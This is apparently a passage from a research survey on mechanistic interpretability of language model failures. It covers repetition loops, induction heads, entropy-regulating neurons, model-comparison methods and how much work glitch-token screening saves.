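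One proposed explanation for why loops persist is that the models studied attend mainly to the beginning of the text and to the last 128 tokens. Once the recent text is repetitive, the model attends to the repetition and becomes more confident in continuing it. This is plausible, but attention to repeated text would rise in any loop because there is more of it to attend to. A better test would be to block attention to the earlier cycles and check whether the model escapes the loop.

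*Qwen-Scope* (2026) tests a cause by intervention. It starts from responses that repeat endlessly and identifies the sparse-autoencoder features whose activation rises most. Amplifying these features made normal responses more repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in responses prone to it. But the features seem to represent repetition in general, so suppressing them might also interfere with song refrains, tables or code.

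Other research identifies components that help produce repetition. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which switching off a small set of "repetition neurons" substantially reduced repetitive text. It studies these neurons together with induction heads because models also rely on the heads to learn from examples in a prompt, so removing the heads impairs that learning.

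Loops that look alike may have different causes. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two mechanisms. One uses a specialised circuit, develops late in training and produces confident predictions. The other appears very early in training and uses no dedicated circuit; attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. If a screen groups all loops together, researchers could average over both mechanisms and describe neither correctly.

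In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of looping in what models fail to learn. When OpenThinker3-1.5B always chose its most likely next token, it looped in 30% of its answers to competition problems. QwQ-32B, the model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned QwQ-32B's distribution perfectly, it would not have looped more often.

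One way this can happen is that making progress is harder to learn than going back. Suppose the training text goes back with probability p at some step and otherwise makes the correct one of n possible moves forward. If the student cannot tell which move is correct, its loss is lowest when

$$P(\text{back}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each forward move}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, going back has a probability of 0.30 and each of the five forward moves has a probability of 0.14. A student that always takes the most likely option therefore goes back every time, although the training text moved forward 70% of the time. The entropy at this step is 1.74 nats, compared with 0.61 for a student that has learned the correct forward move. If real loops begin this way, entropy should be unusually high before the repetition starts.

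Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on paths through a graph with five branches, using the same 70% and 30% figures. These models often looped at low temperature. The experiment studied training and did not examine the activations of a reasoning model. In a real example, they cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue from there. QwQ-32B made progress without looping, so the text alone did not force the loop, but the comparison doesn't identify which part of the smaller model was responsible.

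*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled whether repetition comes from the training text or from the trained network. The two explanations may be compatible. The paper also cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training determines whether induction heads form.

### Neurons that change the entropy itself

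A change in entropy can also come from a mechanism that regulates confidence in general. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token is most likely. They found these neurons by examining the weights of the last layer, not by following up an unusual token.

An entropy neuron adds to the internal state in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. The addition still makes the state larger, so the model divides the state by a larger number s when rescaling it, and all the logits move closer together. Suppose two candidates have logits that differ by 4. Doubling s reduces the difference to 2, which lowers the top token's probability from 98% to 88% and raises the entropy from 0.09 to 0.37 nats without changing which token is most likely.

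To test this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once while letting the rescaling adjust and once while holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for the six entropy neurons they selected, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution also holds the rescaling fixed, so it would miss most of what these neurons do.

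They then traced a longer causal chain in repeated text, from induction heads to an entropy neuron to the model's entropy. They gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model could predict each token easily and its entropy fell. Limiting the neuron's activation to its earlier average made the entropy fall by up to another 70%, so the neuron normally reduces the model's confidence. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level before the repetition.

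Researchers who investigate a high-entropy token may find a neuron that makes the model less confident about many kinds of text. The neuron would explain part of the entropy, but not why those particular tokens were the leading candidates. Measuring the logit difference between two candidates avoids some of this confusion, because scaling down all the logits shrinks the difference without changing its sign.

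### From differences between models to their causes

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) had pairs of language models assign probabilities to about 80 million words of existing text, then looked for kinds of words on which the models differed. They represented each word in context by its two probabilities and 768 numbers from a separate text model, and used a sparse autoencoder to find groups. They kept groups in which the median difference between the models was more than 0.1 in probability or more than 1 in log-probability. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to suggest a description of each group, such as "were" after "if you" in conditional sentences.

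The groups showed differences that an overall average hid. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a much higher perplexity than the base version (13.9 against 9.9), but it predicted the words better in 17 of the 26 groups. Comparisons between Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size produced the most groups, even though the models had almost equal perplexities.

To see whether the differences also occur in generated text, Tjuatja and Neubig sampled 500 texts each from Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B and tested whether each of eight strings appeared more often in the output of the model expected to favour it. Six of the eight results were significant at the 5% level, and three would remain so after a standard correction for making eight comparisons.

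BehaviorBox finds where two models differ, but it doesn't explain the difference. Its autoencoder works on activations from the separate text model, so its features describe the text rather than the computations of the models being compared. It also doesn't intervene on either model. A researcher could apply the patching procedure to one of its groups. For a base model and its chat version, which have the same architecture, this could mean copying activations from one into the other at the word where their probabilities differ.

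### How much work does a screen save?

Studies of glitch tokens come closest to measuring the work a screen saves, because they count how many suspects the researchers had to check:

| Method | Tokens checked | Anomalies confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability screen, GPT-4 (Waligóra) | 1,621 | 478 | 29% |
| Embedding screen, OLMo (Land and Bartolo) | 993 | 175 | 18% |
| No screen, OLMo (Land and Bartolo) | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

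The first two rows use different models and definitions of an anomaly, so they don't show which screen is better, but the two OLMo rows can be compared. The embedding screen found 92% of OLMo's anomalies while checking only 2% of the tokens. Testing the whole vocabulary ten times, which Waligóra did not do, would have cost about $330 at the confirmation stage's rate, instead of $24.

These savings are in computation and in finding anomalies, not in explaining them. None of these studies compares how long it takes to find a cause from a flagged token and from a probe. A probe can show that a layer contains information about a failure without showing that the model uses it, so researchers who start from a probe would still need patching, as would those who start from a flagged token.

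The saving depends on how often the cause lies at a flagged token. In a 1,000-token answer from a 50-layer model, a screen that selects 20 tokens lets a researcher begin with 1,000 of the 50,000 places to patch and search the other 49,000 only if that fails. If q is the chance that the cause lies among the flagged tokens, the expected number of patches is at most

$$1{,}000 + (1-q) \times 49{,}000$$

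This is 5,900 if q is 0.9 and 35,300 if q is 0.3. The cases above suggest that q could be low. GPT-4's unusual probabilities appeared in its answer, but the glitch token was in the prompt. The failure to repeat a word begins with hundreds of earlier copies, and a loop may begin with a failure to make progress long before the text repeats. Even if q is low, the flag is useful because it identifies the logit difference to explain, and attribution may trace that difference back to the earlier token.

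Researchers could compare starting points directly by planting failures with known causes in models. Some participants would start from flagged tokens, some from probes and some from random tokens. The researchers would measure how long each group took to find a patch that removed, say, half of the gap. The random-token group would help show whether the screen was useful or the patching tools could find the cause from any starting point.

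### What researchers would overlook

Screening by token probability misses confident errors, whether it is used to find glitch tokens or hallucinations. If GPT-4 had copied a glitch token wrongly with a probability of 0.99, Waligóra's criteria would not have flagged it. In that task, comparing the answer with the requested token would easily catch the mistake, but most questions have no such check.

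A screen can also miss mechanisms that have little effect on the current token. For example, two components may push its logit in opposite directions and cancel out, but become dangerous in a different context where only one is active. Backup components cause a similar problem during patching, because removing one may change nothing if another takes over. Patching several components together can reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

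Studying only flagged cases can lead to a wrong explanation even of those cases. The repetition features in *Qwen-Scope* became much more active in endless loops, and changing them changed how much the model repeated itself. Comparison with other text suggested that these features represent repetition in general, but someone who looked only at loops could reasonably have concluded that they were specific to a fault.
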